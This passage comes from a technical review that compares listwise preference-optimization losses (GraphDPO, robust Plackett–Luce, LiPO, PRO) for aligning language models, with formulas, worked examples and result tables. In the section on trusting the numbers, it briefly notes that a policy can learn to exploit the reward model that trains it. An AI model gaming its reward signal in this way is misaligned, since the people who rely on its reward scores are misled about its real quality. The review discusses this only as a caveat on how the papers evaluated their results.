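$$P_{\text{mult}} = k!\,\prod_{i \in G} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

In the example this gives 0.19 rather than 0.28, because some draws contain the same response twice. *Mult-DPO* proves that the substitute never exceeds the exact probability, and that the exact probability is at most (1 + W_G/W_B)^{k−1} times the substitute, where W_G and W_B are the total weights of the good and bad responses. This bound loosens as training gives the good responses more weight. The substitute also pulls the good responses' scores together, because repeats are more likely when one of them is favoured. MPO tends to push them apart.

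If the labels form several levels, such as ratings from one to five, we apply the same calculation once at each boundary between levels, comparing the responses at one level with all those below it, and multiply the results.

### GraphDPO: each response against the strictly worse ones

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, take a different route. Their method, GraphDPO, represents the labels as a directed graph with an arrow from response i to response j whenever i is strictly better. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response then competes only with those it beats:

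$$\ell_i = \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j:\,\psi_j < \psi_i} e^{s_j}\Big) - s_i$$

The loss for the list is the average of ℓ_i over all responses that beat at least one other. If all the responses in a list tie, the list has no arrows and contributes nothing.

The GraphDPO loss is the DPO loss when there are two responses and one is the winner. With a strict ranking of K responses, each ℓ_i is one stage of the PL loss, so the GraphDPO loss is the PL-DPO loss divided by K − 1, or 2.60 / 3 = 0.87 in the running example. Apart from the factor of K − 1, the two losses differ only when the labels contain ties.

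For the three right and five wrong answers, GraphDPO initially pushes each right answer up by 0.28 and each wrong one down by 0.17, so no wrong answer rises because of the order in which the answers happened to be stored.

Suppose now that a judge has only sorted the four candidates into A and B against C and D. The losses for two groups then push the scores as follows:

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
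| MPO | +0.16 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| W-MPO, α = 1, using the original labels | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Exact sum over PL orders | +0.52 | +0.42 | −0.53 | −0.40 |
| Multinomial substitute | +0.47 | +0.28 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| GraphDPO | +0.29 | +0.26 | −0.32 | −0.23 |

GraphDPO behaves much like the exact sum, but its pushes are smaller because it averages over A and B. GraphDPO and the exact sum both give the larger push to A because it has the lower score of the two good responses, while MPO gives the larger push to B. If B's score rose to 5, GraphDPO would still push A up by 0.29.

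Program synthesis offers more levels, because a solution can pass some of its tests. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe a prompt whose eight solutions passed 100%, 100%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 0% of the tests. These form three classes with 21 arrows between them, and the other seven of the 28 pairs are ties. All the members of a class beat the same set of responses, which allows a quick calculation in three passes:

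1. Add up e^s within each class.
2. Starting from the worst class, keep a running total of these sums. This gives the combined weight of everything below each class.
3. Compute ℓ_i for each response from its own score and that total.

The computation grows in proportion to K, whereas comparing all pairs grows with K². This saving has had no practical effect so far. The experiments used a simple quadratic version because, with eight or nine responses per prompt, the loss is a negligible part of the computation. The shortcut doesn't work for a graph without such layers, where the computation grows with the number of arrows.

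The method also puts two programs in the same class if they pass different tests at the same rate, on the grounds that neither is clearly better. It therefore treats incomparable responses as tied only when their pass rates are equal. A program that passes tests 1 to 6 still gets an arrow over one that passes tests 6 to 10, although each passes tests that the other fails. The graph could omit that arrow or give doubtful comparisons fractional weights, but all the experiments used ordered classes.

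### How GraphDPO performed

Liu, Sun and colleagues used two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained the version built for step-by-step reasoning on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), and the version tuned to follow instructions on APPS, a set of programming problems. During training, the model wrote eight new responses to each prompt, and a program checked them. A penalty for moving away from the reference model gradually fell to zero over the run.

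The baselines include GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with the group's average, and SPIN, a self-play method that trains on pairs. PRO uses the Plackett–Luce loss on a strict ranking. The table gives accuracy in percent, which for APPS is the pass rate on hidden tests.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
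| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.15 | 54.80 | 59.08 |
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO, one pair per list | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| SPIN | 88.10 | 79.80 | 65.20 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| MPO | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.75 | 88.87 | 73.76 |

GraphDPO leads on all three tests. The last row adds a verified reference solution to each list as an extra winner, with a weight that declines from 2.5 to 1 during training on GSM8K. The paper reports a lead over SWEPO on GSM8K of about 14 times the pooled standard deviation between runs, but that is for the version with reference solutions, which SWEPO didn't have. Without them, the lead is 1.1 points, or between four and five standard deviations. On MATH-500, GraphDPO beats LiPO by 2.0 points,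 but with only 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

MPO and SWEPO do well on the mathematics problems, where the labels form two groups, but score below DPO on APPS, where splitting the responses into two groups discards their partial pass rates. The differences on APPS are about as large as the variation between runs, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Some of the improvement over the untrained model may have little to do with ranking. That model was built for long reasoning, yet it scored only 32.8% on MATH-500 with responses limited to 2,000 tokens. If many of its answers hit that limit before finishing, every training method could have raised the score a lot just by shortening its answers. This wouldn't explain the differences between the methods unless some shortened answers more effectively than others.

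How much of GraphDPO's advantage comes from handling ties? The best evidence is a comparison with PRO on GSM8K, in which both methods went through the same training pipeline with one matched random seed:

| Responses per prompt | PRO | GraphDPO | GraphDPO with reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7 | 88.78 | 91.81 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 92.04 | 92.12 |
| 6 | | 92.13 | 92.65 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 92.42 | 92.75 |

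With two responses per prompt, PRO and GraphDPO have identical losses when one response is right and the other is wrong. The losses differ only when both are right or both are wrong, in which case PRO trains on an arbitrary winner and GraphDPO skips the prompt. GraphDPO scored 2.1 points higher in this setting, more than half of its lead with four and eight responses. The evidence is weak because it comes from one seed, but it supports the claim that inventing preferences between tied responses does harm.

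It also casts doubt on the DPO baseline, which took the best and worst of eight responses. On GSM8K, that means one right answer and one wrong one if the list has both. GraphDPO with two responses is essentially DPO on a single pair, yet it scored 1.7 points higher than the baseline despite having fewer responses to choose from. So some of GraphDPO's 5.4-point lead over DPO must come from something other than longer lists. The baseline may have done worse because it also formed pairs from lists in which all eight answers tied.

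It is not clear that ties explain the lead over LiPO. Liu, Sun and colleagues say that strict listwise methods, including LiPO, pass gradients through arbitrary orderings of tied responses. But the published LiPO-λ loss gives tied pairs no weight, so this criticism would apply only if their implementation had turned the ties into ranks. The all-pairs loss also ignores ties, so it would have been a useful baseline for testing whether comparing a response with all the worse ones at once has any advantage over comparing it with them one at a time.

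Going from two to four responses raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but going from four to eight added only 0.4. This is partly because the responses are labeled only right or wrong, and GraphDPO learns nothing from a list unless it contains both kinds. If the model had the same 81% chance of solving every problem, 31% of lists of two would be mixed, compared with 57% of lists of four and 82% of lists of eight. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares are lower.

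A reference solution compensates for short lists by supplying a winner even when every sampled answer is wrong. It added 3.0 points with two responses and 0.3 with eight. When the researchers gave PRO the same solutions with eight responses, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.3%, so the reference solutions alone don't account for GraphDPO's results. The researchers wrapped the solutions in the format the model uses for reasoning, which made them resemble its own output, and they acknowledge that this may exaggerate the solutions' benefit.

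The evidence that deeper graphs help is weaker. The paper groups 400 APPS problems by the number of classes among the untrained model's eight solutions, and reports that GraphDPO improved the pass rate by 16.8 points for two classes, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. The last group has only 13 problems. The two-class group has 329, but the paper also reports that only 188 of the 400 problems (47%) had two or more classes, so this group must include about 212 problems on which all the solutions tied. The model may always solve or always fail many of those, which would leave less room for improvement whichever loss function is used.

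### When the ranking itself is wrong

Ties are a case of missing information. A ranking can also be complete and wrong, because annotators are inconsistent, two responses are nearly equal, or the reward model makes mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* modifies the PL loss for this case. It assumes that the observed ranking deserves a probability of at least 1 − ρ and lets an imaginary adversary spread the remaining ρ over any rankings at all. The adversary's best choice is to put everything on the ranking with the highest PL loss. This gives

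$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed}) + \rho\,\max_{\tau}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\tau)$$

where τ runs over all K! rankings.

Finding the maximum loss takes only a sort, because the ranking with the highest loss lists the candidates from the lowest score to the highest. Suppose a ranking places a higher-scoring response directly above a lower-scoring one, and we swap them. The product of the numerators in the PL probability stays the same, and so do all the denominators except the one for the second of the two positions. That denominator now includes the higher-scoring response instead of the lower-scoring one, so it grows, which makes the ranking less likely and raises its loss. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the candidates in ascending order.

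In the running example, the worst ranking is D, C, A, B. Its three stages have losses of 1.83, 1.35 and 0.85, for a total of 4.04, while the judge's ranking has a loss of 2.60. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 2.60 + 0.05 × 4.04, or about 2.68.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the judge's ranking | +0.74 | +0.16 | −0.09 | −0.80 |
| Push from the worst ranking | −0.01 | −1.36 | +0.52 | +0.84 |
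| Robust loss, ρ = 0.05 | +0.70 | +0.08 | −0.06 | −0.72 |
| Robust loss, ρ = 0.10 | +0.66 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.64 |

The worst ranking lowers high scores and raises low ones, so the extra term keeps the scores from spreading out. With two responses, training stops widening the gap when the policy gives the preferred response a 1 − ρ probability of winning. For ρ = 0.05, that is a score difference of log 19, or about 2.9. Plain DPO has no such limit. If ρ is too large, the policy learns nothing, because the optimum gives every response the same score. This happens once ρ reaches 0.5 for two responses, or about 0.59 for four.

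This protection limits how far training moves the model toward a wrong label, but it doesn't slow the start of that movement. Suppose the judge wrongly promotes D, which has the lowest score, to first place. Plain PL-DPO and the robust loss both push D up by 0.84, because the worst ranking also puts D first. More generally, if a label completely contradicts the model's ranking, the observed ranking is the worst ranking and the robust loss equals the ordinary one. The extra term starts to hold D back only after D's score has overtaken some of the others. The smoothed count in Mallows-RMJ does nearly the reverse, because it discounts labels that strongly disagree with the model.

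### Tests with corrupted rankings

The offline experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback's four-response lists after deliberately corrupting some of the rankings. Near-tie corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. Top-rank corruption moves a lower response to first place. The table shows Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on clean held-out rankings.

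| Training rankings | DPO, 0.6B | PL, 0.6B | Robust PL, 0.6B | DPO, 8B | PL, 8B | Robust PL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% of lists | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, all lists | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% of lists | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
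| Top-rank, all lists | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The type of error matters more than the choice of loss. Swapping near-ties in every list, much as arbitrary tie-breaking would, lowered the larger PL model's τ by 0.04, while putting the wrong response first in every list lowered it by 0.26. A wrong first response harms DPO more than PL because DPO's only pair includes that response, whereas a full ranking still has the other three in the right order. On Qwen2.5-7B, top-rank errors in 40% of the lists reduced DPO's τ from 0.333 to 0.138 and PL's only from 0.390 to 0.341.

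Robust PL with ρ = 0.05 beats plain PL in all eight corrupted cases in the table and loses in both clean ones. Except under the most extreme corruption, where every list has a false winner, its gains are between 0.005 and 0.018, about the same as its losses on clean data. These gains are also small compared with the noise in the experiment, since the paper reports τ values of both 0.284 and 0.261 for Qwen3-0.6B trained on clean rankings with ρ = 0.10. The gains of 0.035 and 0.043 under the most extreme corruption are more convincing, but robust PL's τ is still only 56% of its clean-data value for the small model and 42% for the large one.

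ρ needs to be set carefully. With ρ = 0.10, the robust loss beat plain PL in only one of the eight corrupted cases. In a wider sweep on the small model with 40% near-tie corruption, τ was 0.268 without the extra term, 0.274 at ρ = 0.05, 0.226 at 0.3 and 0.103 at 0.5. It was close to zero from 0.7 upwards, which fits the point at which equal scores become the best solution.

Two robust versions of DPO, which give more weight to pairs with a high loss, did no better under severe corruption. When every list had a false winner, they scored −0.056 and −0.016 on the larger model, below plain DPO. Mislabelled pairs tend to have a high loss, so giving high-loss pairs more weight can amplify the errors. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model tells good responses from bad, robust PL trained on clean rankings scored 62.6% for the small model and 62.0% for the large one, compared with 61.2% and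 62.0% for plain PL.

In the online experiments, the policy generated candidate responses and a fixed reward model ranked them, so the ranking errors arose naturally. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one marked as better in the dataset.

| Candidates and ρ | Reward model, 0.6B | GPT-4, 0.6B | Reward model, 8B | GPT-4, 8B |
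|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ρ = 0 | 61.7% | 7.8% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| 2, ρ = 0.02 | 62.9% | 10.2% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| 2, ρ = 0.05 | 56.2% | 7.1% | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 4, ρ = 0 | 61.7% | 5.9% | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 4, ρ = 0.02 | 64.1% | 10.5% | 65.2% | 24.2% |
| 4, ρ = 0.05 | 61.7% | 9.4% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Without the robust term, four candidates were no better than two, and GPT-4 preferred the results slightly less often. The paper concludes that longer lists bring more ranking errors along with more information, and that the robust term makes them useful. The table fits the first claim, but the second is harder to establish. With the best ρ for each model, the robust term raised GPT-4's preference rate by 4.6 and 5.1 points for lists of four, about twice its gains for lists of two, but part of that difference only made up for a lower starting point. Lists of four finished only 0.3 and 1.2 points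 ahead of lists of two. The reward-model percentages are all consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, which would put the standard error at about three points. The best ρ also differed between the two models, and the paper chose it using the same prompts it used to measure the result.

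## Do listwise losses beat pairwise losses on the same responses?

A fair test uses the same prompts, responses and labels for every loss, so that only the formula differs. Liu and colleagues ran the main test of this kind in 2024, with seven losses and lists of eight responses. PL-DPO did no better than the all-pairs loss. LiPO-λ beat both, leading the all-pairs loss by one to three percentage points when an outside language model judged the answers.

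### Seven losses, one set of lists

The policy was T5-large, which has 770 million parameters and was small even in 2024. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and on helpful dialogues from Anthropic (HH), then sampled eight responses to each prompt from it and labelled them with their 11-billion-parameter reward model. The pairwise losses used every pair in each list. The paper's count of 64 pairs includes both orders and each response paired with itself, so at most 28 pairs have a distinct winner to learn from. All seven losses used β = 0.05 and the same learning rate.

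The results are win rates, the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model's response beat the dataset's reference text. One judge was the reward model that had labelled the training data. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model, which compared each pair of texts eight times, four times in each order.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, reward model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
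| Pointwise, squared error | 49.43 ± 1.18 | 39.94 ± 1.22 | 57.55 ± 1.22 | 21.97 ± 0.85 |
| Pointwise, sigmoid | 64.14 ± 1.16 | 49.28 ± 1.27 | 71.35 ± 1.11 | 25.72 ± 0.87 |
| Softmax | 75.40 ± 0.98 | 58.60 ± 1.22 | 73.21 ± 1.07 | 28.87 ± 0.95 |
| All pairs, hinge | 87.23 ± 0.78 | 67.16 ± 1.15 | 89.68 ± 0.72 | 42.07 ± 1.01 |
| All pairs, DPO | 88.52 ± 0.74 | 67.09 ± 1.17 | 91.11 ± 0.66 | 44.80 ± 1.00 |
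| PL-DPO | 88.27 ± 0.76 | 67.13 ± 1.08 | 90.61 ± 0.72 | 43.25 ± 1.02 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 ± 0.65 | 68.26 ± 1.05 | 92.60 ± 0.62 | 47.90 ± 0.98 |

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)), so it is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other. The sigmoid loss moves σ(s) toward the label.

The pointwise losses did badly. Squared error did so because every score is 0 at the start of training and every label is positive, so the loss pushes all eight responses up, including the worst. The sigmoid loss pushes down responses with labels below 0.5, but it still ties each score to an absolute level that the ranking doesn't need. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) also reports a gap between pointwise and pairwise methods on ordinary preference pairs. It attributes the gap to limited model capacity, some of which has to be used to adjust this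 level instead of learning the ranking.

The softmax loss, which is listwise, performed clearly worse than both pairwise losses. Liu and colleagues note that it works best with sparse labels such as clicks, whereas all eight responses here are plausible. Since the labels on a list average about 0.5, a response with a label of 0.6 gets a target share of 15%, barely above the 12.5% it would get if all eight labels were equal.

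PL-DPO and the all-pairs DPO loss tied on TL;DR with PaLM 2 as judge. On HH, PL-DPO was 1.55 points behind, slightly more than the margin of error of about 1.4 on that difference. LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.17 points on TL;DR, within a margin of about 1.6, and by 3.10 on HH, well outside it. (These margins treat the win rates as independent. The losses faced the same test prompts, so a direct paired comparison might give narrower ones.)

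The choice between two pairwise losses, DPO and hinge, mattered almost as much as the choice between pairwise and listwise losses. On HH, the DPO loss beat the hinge loss by 2.73 points.

Liu and colleagues say that PL-DPO gained nothing from modelling the whole ranking because it enforces an order without regard to the label values. But the all-pairs loss ignores those values too. They also suggest that pairs are less prone to "ill-behaved listwise behaviors", but this doesn't identify a mechanism. One possible explanation is PL-DPO's lopsided gradient, which at first pushes the worst of eight responses down about twice as hard as it pushes the best one up. Nobody seems to have tested whether this matters.

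### A larger policy, human raters and human rankings

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison of the three main losses with an 11-billion-parameter T5 policy. They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the three models' responses side by side from 1 to 5 and pick the best. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided the winner. A final test used the human rankings in OpenAssistant, with three responses per prompt and no reward model.

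| Test | All-pairs DPO | PL-DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, TL;DR, 11B | 82.38 ± 0.85 | 81.96 ± 0.92 | 83.79 ± 0.88 |
| PaLM 2, HH, 11B | 68.81 ± 0.94 | 68.84 ± 0.91 | 69.81 ± 0.91 |
| People's choice (mean rating), TL;DR, 770M | 19% (3.63) | 16% (3.67) | 40% (3.80) |
| People's choice (mean rating), HH, 770M | 20% (3.66) | 20% (3.66) | 27% (3.72) |
| People's choice (mean rating), TL;DR, 11B | 25% (3.86) | 19% (3.81) | 27% (3.90) |
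| PaLM 2, OpenAssistant, 770M | 25.48 | 23.54 | 27.10 |

The strongest evidence for LiPO-λ is the human evaluation of the small model's summaries. People picked its summary twice as often as the one from all-pairs DPO, although the difference in PaLM 2's evaluation was only about a point. These results are compatible because two models can beat a reference text equally often and still differ in a direct comparison. But the advantage nearly disappeared with the larger policy, where people chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and all-pairs DPO 25%. The gap in PaLM 2's evaluation of dialogue also narrowed, from 3.1 points to 1.0.

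Model size affected win rate far more than the choice of loss did. Moving from the small policy to the large one raised all-pairs DPO's win rate by 15 points on TL;DR and 24 on HH.

The OpenAssistant results add very little evidence. LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.6 points, but with only 155 test prompts, that is a difference of two or three prompts, and each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

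### What happened as the lists grew

Liu and colleagues also varied the list size on TL;DR. Most methods improved when given more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

The comparison between losses at any one list size is fair. The rise in each curve as lists get longer is harder to interpret, because longer lists add responses and judgments as well as changing what the loss can do with them. They also improve the labels, because a winning chance averaged over eight comparisons is less noisy than one based on a single comparison. Every loss benefits from a more accurate order, but of these three only LiPO-λ also uses the sizes of the labels, which might explain why it gained the most.

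### How far to trust these numbers

The reward model's win rates deserve the least weight, because the same model labelled the training data and selected which checkpoint of each run to keep. On HH, it preferred LiPO-λ's response to the reference text 93% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so only 48% of the time. Liu and colleagues included PaLM 2 because a policy can learn to exploit the reward model that trains it. This is only a partial safeguard, since PaLM 2 judged checkpoints that the reward model had selected. That selection might favour LiPO-λ, whose loss follows the reward model's labels most closely.

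The widths of the intervals are almost exactly what random sampling of 6,000 test prompts for TL;DR and 9,000 for HH would produce. The intervals therefore cover chance in the choice of prompts, but not the variation from training the same model again with another random seed. This omission matters because the leads are only one to three points.

A shared β may not suit every loss equally well either. In the PPA experiments, changing β alone moved the win rate by up to six points. LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO in win rate against the reference texts was never more than about three points. Tuning β separately for each loss might shrink or widen that lead.

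### PRO is a different method

The LiPO paper labels one row of its tables "DPO_PL (PRO)" and states that its Plackett–Luce loss is equivalent to both methods, but the proof covers only PL-DPO. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, which has the same stage-by-stage structure as PL-DPO but differs from it in three ways.

PRO has no reference policy. Its score a is the response's average log-probability per token. It also multiplies each score by a gap in reward, and adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss that teaches the model to imitate the best response:

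$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\,g_{kk}a_k}}{\sum_{i \ge k} e^{\,g_{ki}a_i}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here g_ki is how much higher the reward model scored response k than response i, and g_kk is the largest of these gaps at stage k.

Suppose the four candidates in the running example have equal scores of −1, and their labels serve as rewards. PRO's first stage then pushes A up by 0.64 and B, C and D down by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16, with the smallest decreases for the responses closest to A in quality. Without the reward gaps, all three would go down by 0.25. The pushes in PRO add up to +0.28 here, whereas those in PL-DPO always add up to zero.

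PRO needed at least one of these additions to work well. With LLaMA-7B and three responses per prompt, one of them from the model Alpaca, PRO reached an average reward of 58.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the fine-tuning loss gave 59.7, and removing the reward gaps gave 58.4. Removing both gave 32.3, and the text's word overlap with the reference answers fell almost to zero. So a bare Plackett–Luce loss on the policy's own probabilities can severely degrade a model. PL-DPO lacks both additions but still worked well in the LiPO tests, probably because its scores are relative to a reference policy. LiPO's results for PL-DPO are therefore little evidence about PRO. *Follow the Winners* (2026) still conflates the two methods, describing LiPO and PRO as using the same Plackett–Luce likelihood.

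PRO's comparison with DPO doesn't show that ranking lists is better. PRO beat DPO by 55.4 to 52.8 even on pairs, where it had no extra responses to rank. With a third response from Alpaca, PRO trailed slightly, 58.7 to 59.3, and with a third response from ChatGPT, it led by 68.0 to 64.1.

The fine-tuning term also complicates PRO's results on list length. Song and colleagues set its weight w to 0.05(K − 1)², which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.8 for lists of five, so longer lists increase imitation as well as ranking. Imitation alone can do well. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B on 24,000 prompts with two, three or four responses each. Going from two responses to four raised the average reward from 55.2 to 57.3 for PRO, and from 54.6 to 57.3 for fine-tuning on only the top response. Adding candidates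 improves the best response on the list, and a model can learn from that response without seeing the rest of the ranking.

### When the baseline sees fewer responses

Many papers compare a listwise loss with DPO trained on one pair per list, so any advantage could come from the loss or from the additional responses. Arguments for listwise training often make the same comparison, and so don't apply to a DPO loss that uses all the pairs. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* correctly says that the Plackett–Luce loss is more informative than any single pair from the list, and *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* correctly objects that DPO learns from one sampled pair and ignores the other good responses.

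Two studies from earlier sections trained DPO on both one pair and all pairs, which shows how large this effect can be. In the DRPO experiments, going from one pair to all pairs raised the win rate by 5.6 points on the smaller model and 8.6 on the larger. In the PPA experiments, it raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.0 points with Mistral but lowered it by 0.8 with Qwen. PL-DPO scored more than seven points higher than one-pair DPO in both DRPO tests, but compared with all-pairs DPO it was 1.8 points ahead in one and 1.1 behind in the other.

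The confound is worse when the baseline also samples fewer responses. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), the iterative DPO baseline generates two responses per prompt, while the new method, LARPO, generates ten and uses the top one and the bottom three. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of two is only 0.6 above, so LARPO learns from better examples regardless of its loss function.

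The next table sorts the comparisons by what the DPO baseline trained on. Differences are in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Study | DPO baseline | Same data? | Listwise result relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LiPO, 2024 | All pairs from 8 | Yes | PL-DPO −1.9 to 0.0; LiPO-λ +1.0 to +3.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, DRPO, 2024 | All pairs from 8 | Yes | PL-DPO −1.1 and +1.8; LiPO-λ +1.7 and +6.8 |
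| Zhao and colleagues, PPA, 2024 | All pairs from 8 | Yes | PL-DPO −0.1 to +0.7; LiPO-λ +0.8 to +3.3 (AlpacaEval) |
| Song and colleagues, PRO, 2023 | Pairs; use of third response unclear | Only for K = 2 | PRO −0.6 to +3.9 reward points |
| Tang and Feng, RCPO, 2025 | Best and worst of 5 | No | Mallows-RMJ, top 2: +12.8 raw, +0.7 length-controlled (Llama) |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues, GraphDPO, 2026 | Best and worst of 8 | No | GraphDPO +4.6 to +5.4 |
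| *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, 2026 | One pair from 4 | No | PL-DPO −0.010 and +0.046 in Kendall's τ (clean data) |

The three controlled studies contain ten comparisons in which a language model judged the answers. PL-DPO beat the all-pairs loss in five and trailed it in five. LiPO-λ beat the all-pairs loss in all ten, with a median lead of about 1.6 points.

That is stronger evidence for LiPO-λ than the original paper alone could give, because the researchers in the DRPO and PPA studies were proposing rival methods and had no reason to favor it. When a reward model judged the PPA experiments instead, however, LiPO-λ trailed the all-pairs loss on all three models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The ten comparisons also share tasks and lists, so they aren't independent.

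All three controlled studies date from 2024 and use policies with at most 11 billion parameters. The 2025 and 2026 studies in the table use newer models but leave out the all-pairs baseline, so they don't test whether the LiPO result replicates. Adding that baseline would take little extra work, because anyone who has trained PL-DPO on a list already has the scores that the all-pairs loss needs.

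### Does a better ranking mean better answers?

All of these losses train the model to rank responses, assuming that a model that ranks well will also write well. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference-trained models do rank well. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other.

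Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one set, four well-known chat models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Part of that is an effect of length, since longer responses have lower probabilities and people often prefer them. Using the average log-probability per token raised the figures to 53% or 54%, still close to a coin toss. (For the four-response lists in UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues required the whole order to be right, which a random ranking would achieve only 4% of the time.)

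They then worked out how well a perfectly trained model would do. If a share α of judges prefers y_w, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, if 70% of judges prefer one response, training should multiply the odds of that response by about 4,800, enough to correct most of the reference model's mistakes. For the four chat models, the ideal accuracy was typically above 90% without length adjustment. Comparing the models with this ideal is a little unfair to them, because it assumes they trained on the test data.

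That objection doesn't apply to the training experiments. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked how each model ranked the pairs it was trained on. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the gaps between responses that were already in the right order.

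The reason is that DPO's score measures change relative to the reference. Let c be the reference's log-odds in favour of the worse response. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once s_w − s_l reaches βc, or equivalently once

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Suppose β = 0.1 and c = 20. A preferred response that is 20 tokens longer can produce this gap through length alone if each extra token has a probability of about 37%. The loss on this pair starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.13 before the order flips, so it can fall by more than three-quarters while the ranking stays wrong.

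The same condition applies to every pair on a list when the loss uses the score s. PL-DPO and LiPO-λ can put all eight scores in the right order while the policy still assigns the highest probability to the worst response. PRO and DRPO avoid this problem because their scores follow the policy's own probabilities.

Ranking responses in the right order doesn't guarantee better answers. Chen and colleagues also tracked Pythia-2.8B's win rate, using GPT-4 to compare 500 responses to training prompts. Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They saw a similar pattern when they varied how strongly the reference entered the loss. They suspect that widening the gaps between responses too much damages the general writing ability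 the model had before alignment.

A policy's ranking of the listed answers can improve while the answers it writes get worse. Suppose a policy writes A 2% of the time, B 4% of the time, and something outside the list otherwise. Training raises A to 3% and lowers B to 1%, which puts them in the right order but moves the other 2% that B lost to answers outside the list. If A is labeled 0.9 and B is labeled 0.6, average quality falls when those outside answers are worth less than 0.45.

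Two of the same researchers, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), later made this argument general in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two requirements for evaluating a model from preference data. The measure must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's answer, and it must weight answers by how often the model gives them. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second requirement, because the model may almost never write the responses in the dataset. A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, so they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss.

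Other researchers still find ranking accuracy useful. *AMaPO* (2025) uses it as its main tool for studying training because win rates are expensive to measure. The paper cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance while the trained model stays close to the reference model. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found that larger and instruction-tuned models agree more with a reference set of preferences, though it tested one model family on one dataset.

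Held-out ranking scores therefore can't replace win rates when evaluating listwise losses. PL-DPO's higher Kendall's τ with Qwen3-8B in the last row of the table shows that it learned to order responses better than DPO did from one pair, but it doesn't show whether PL-DPO's own answers were better.

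## How much information does a longer ranking carry?

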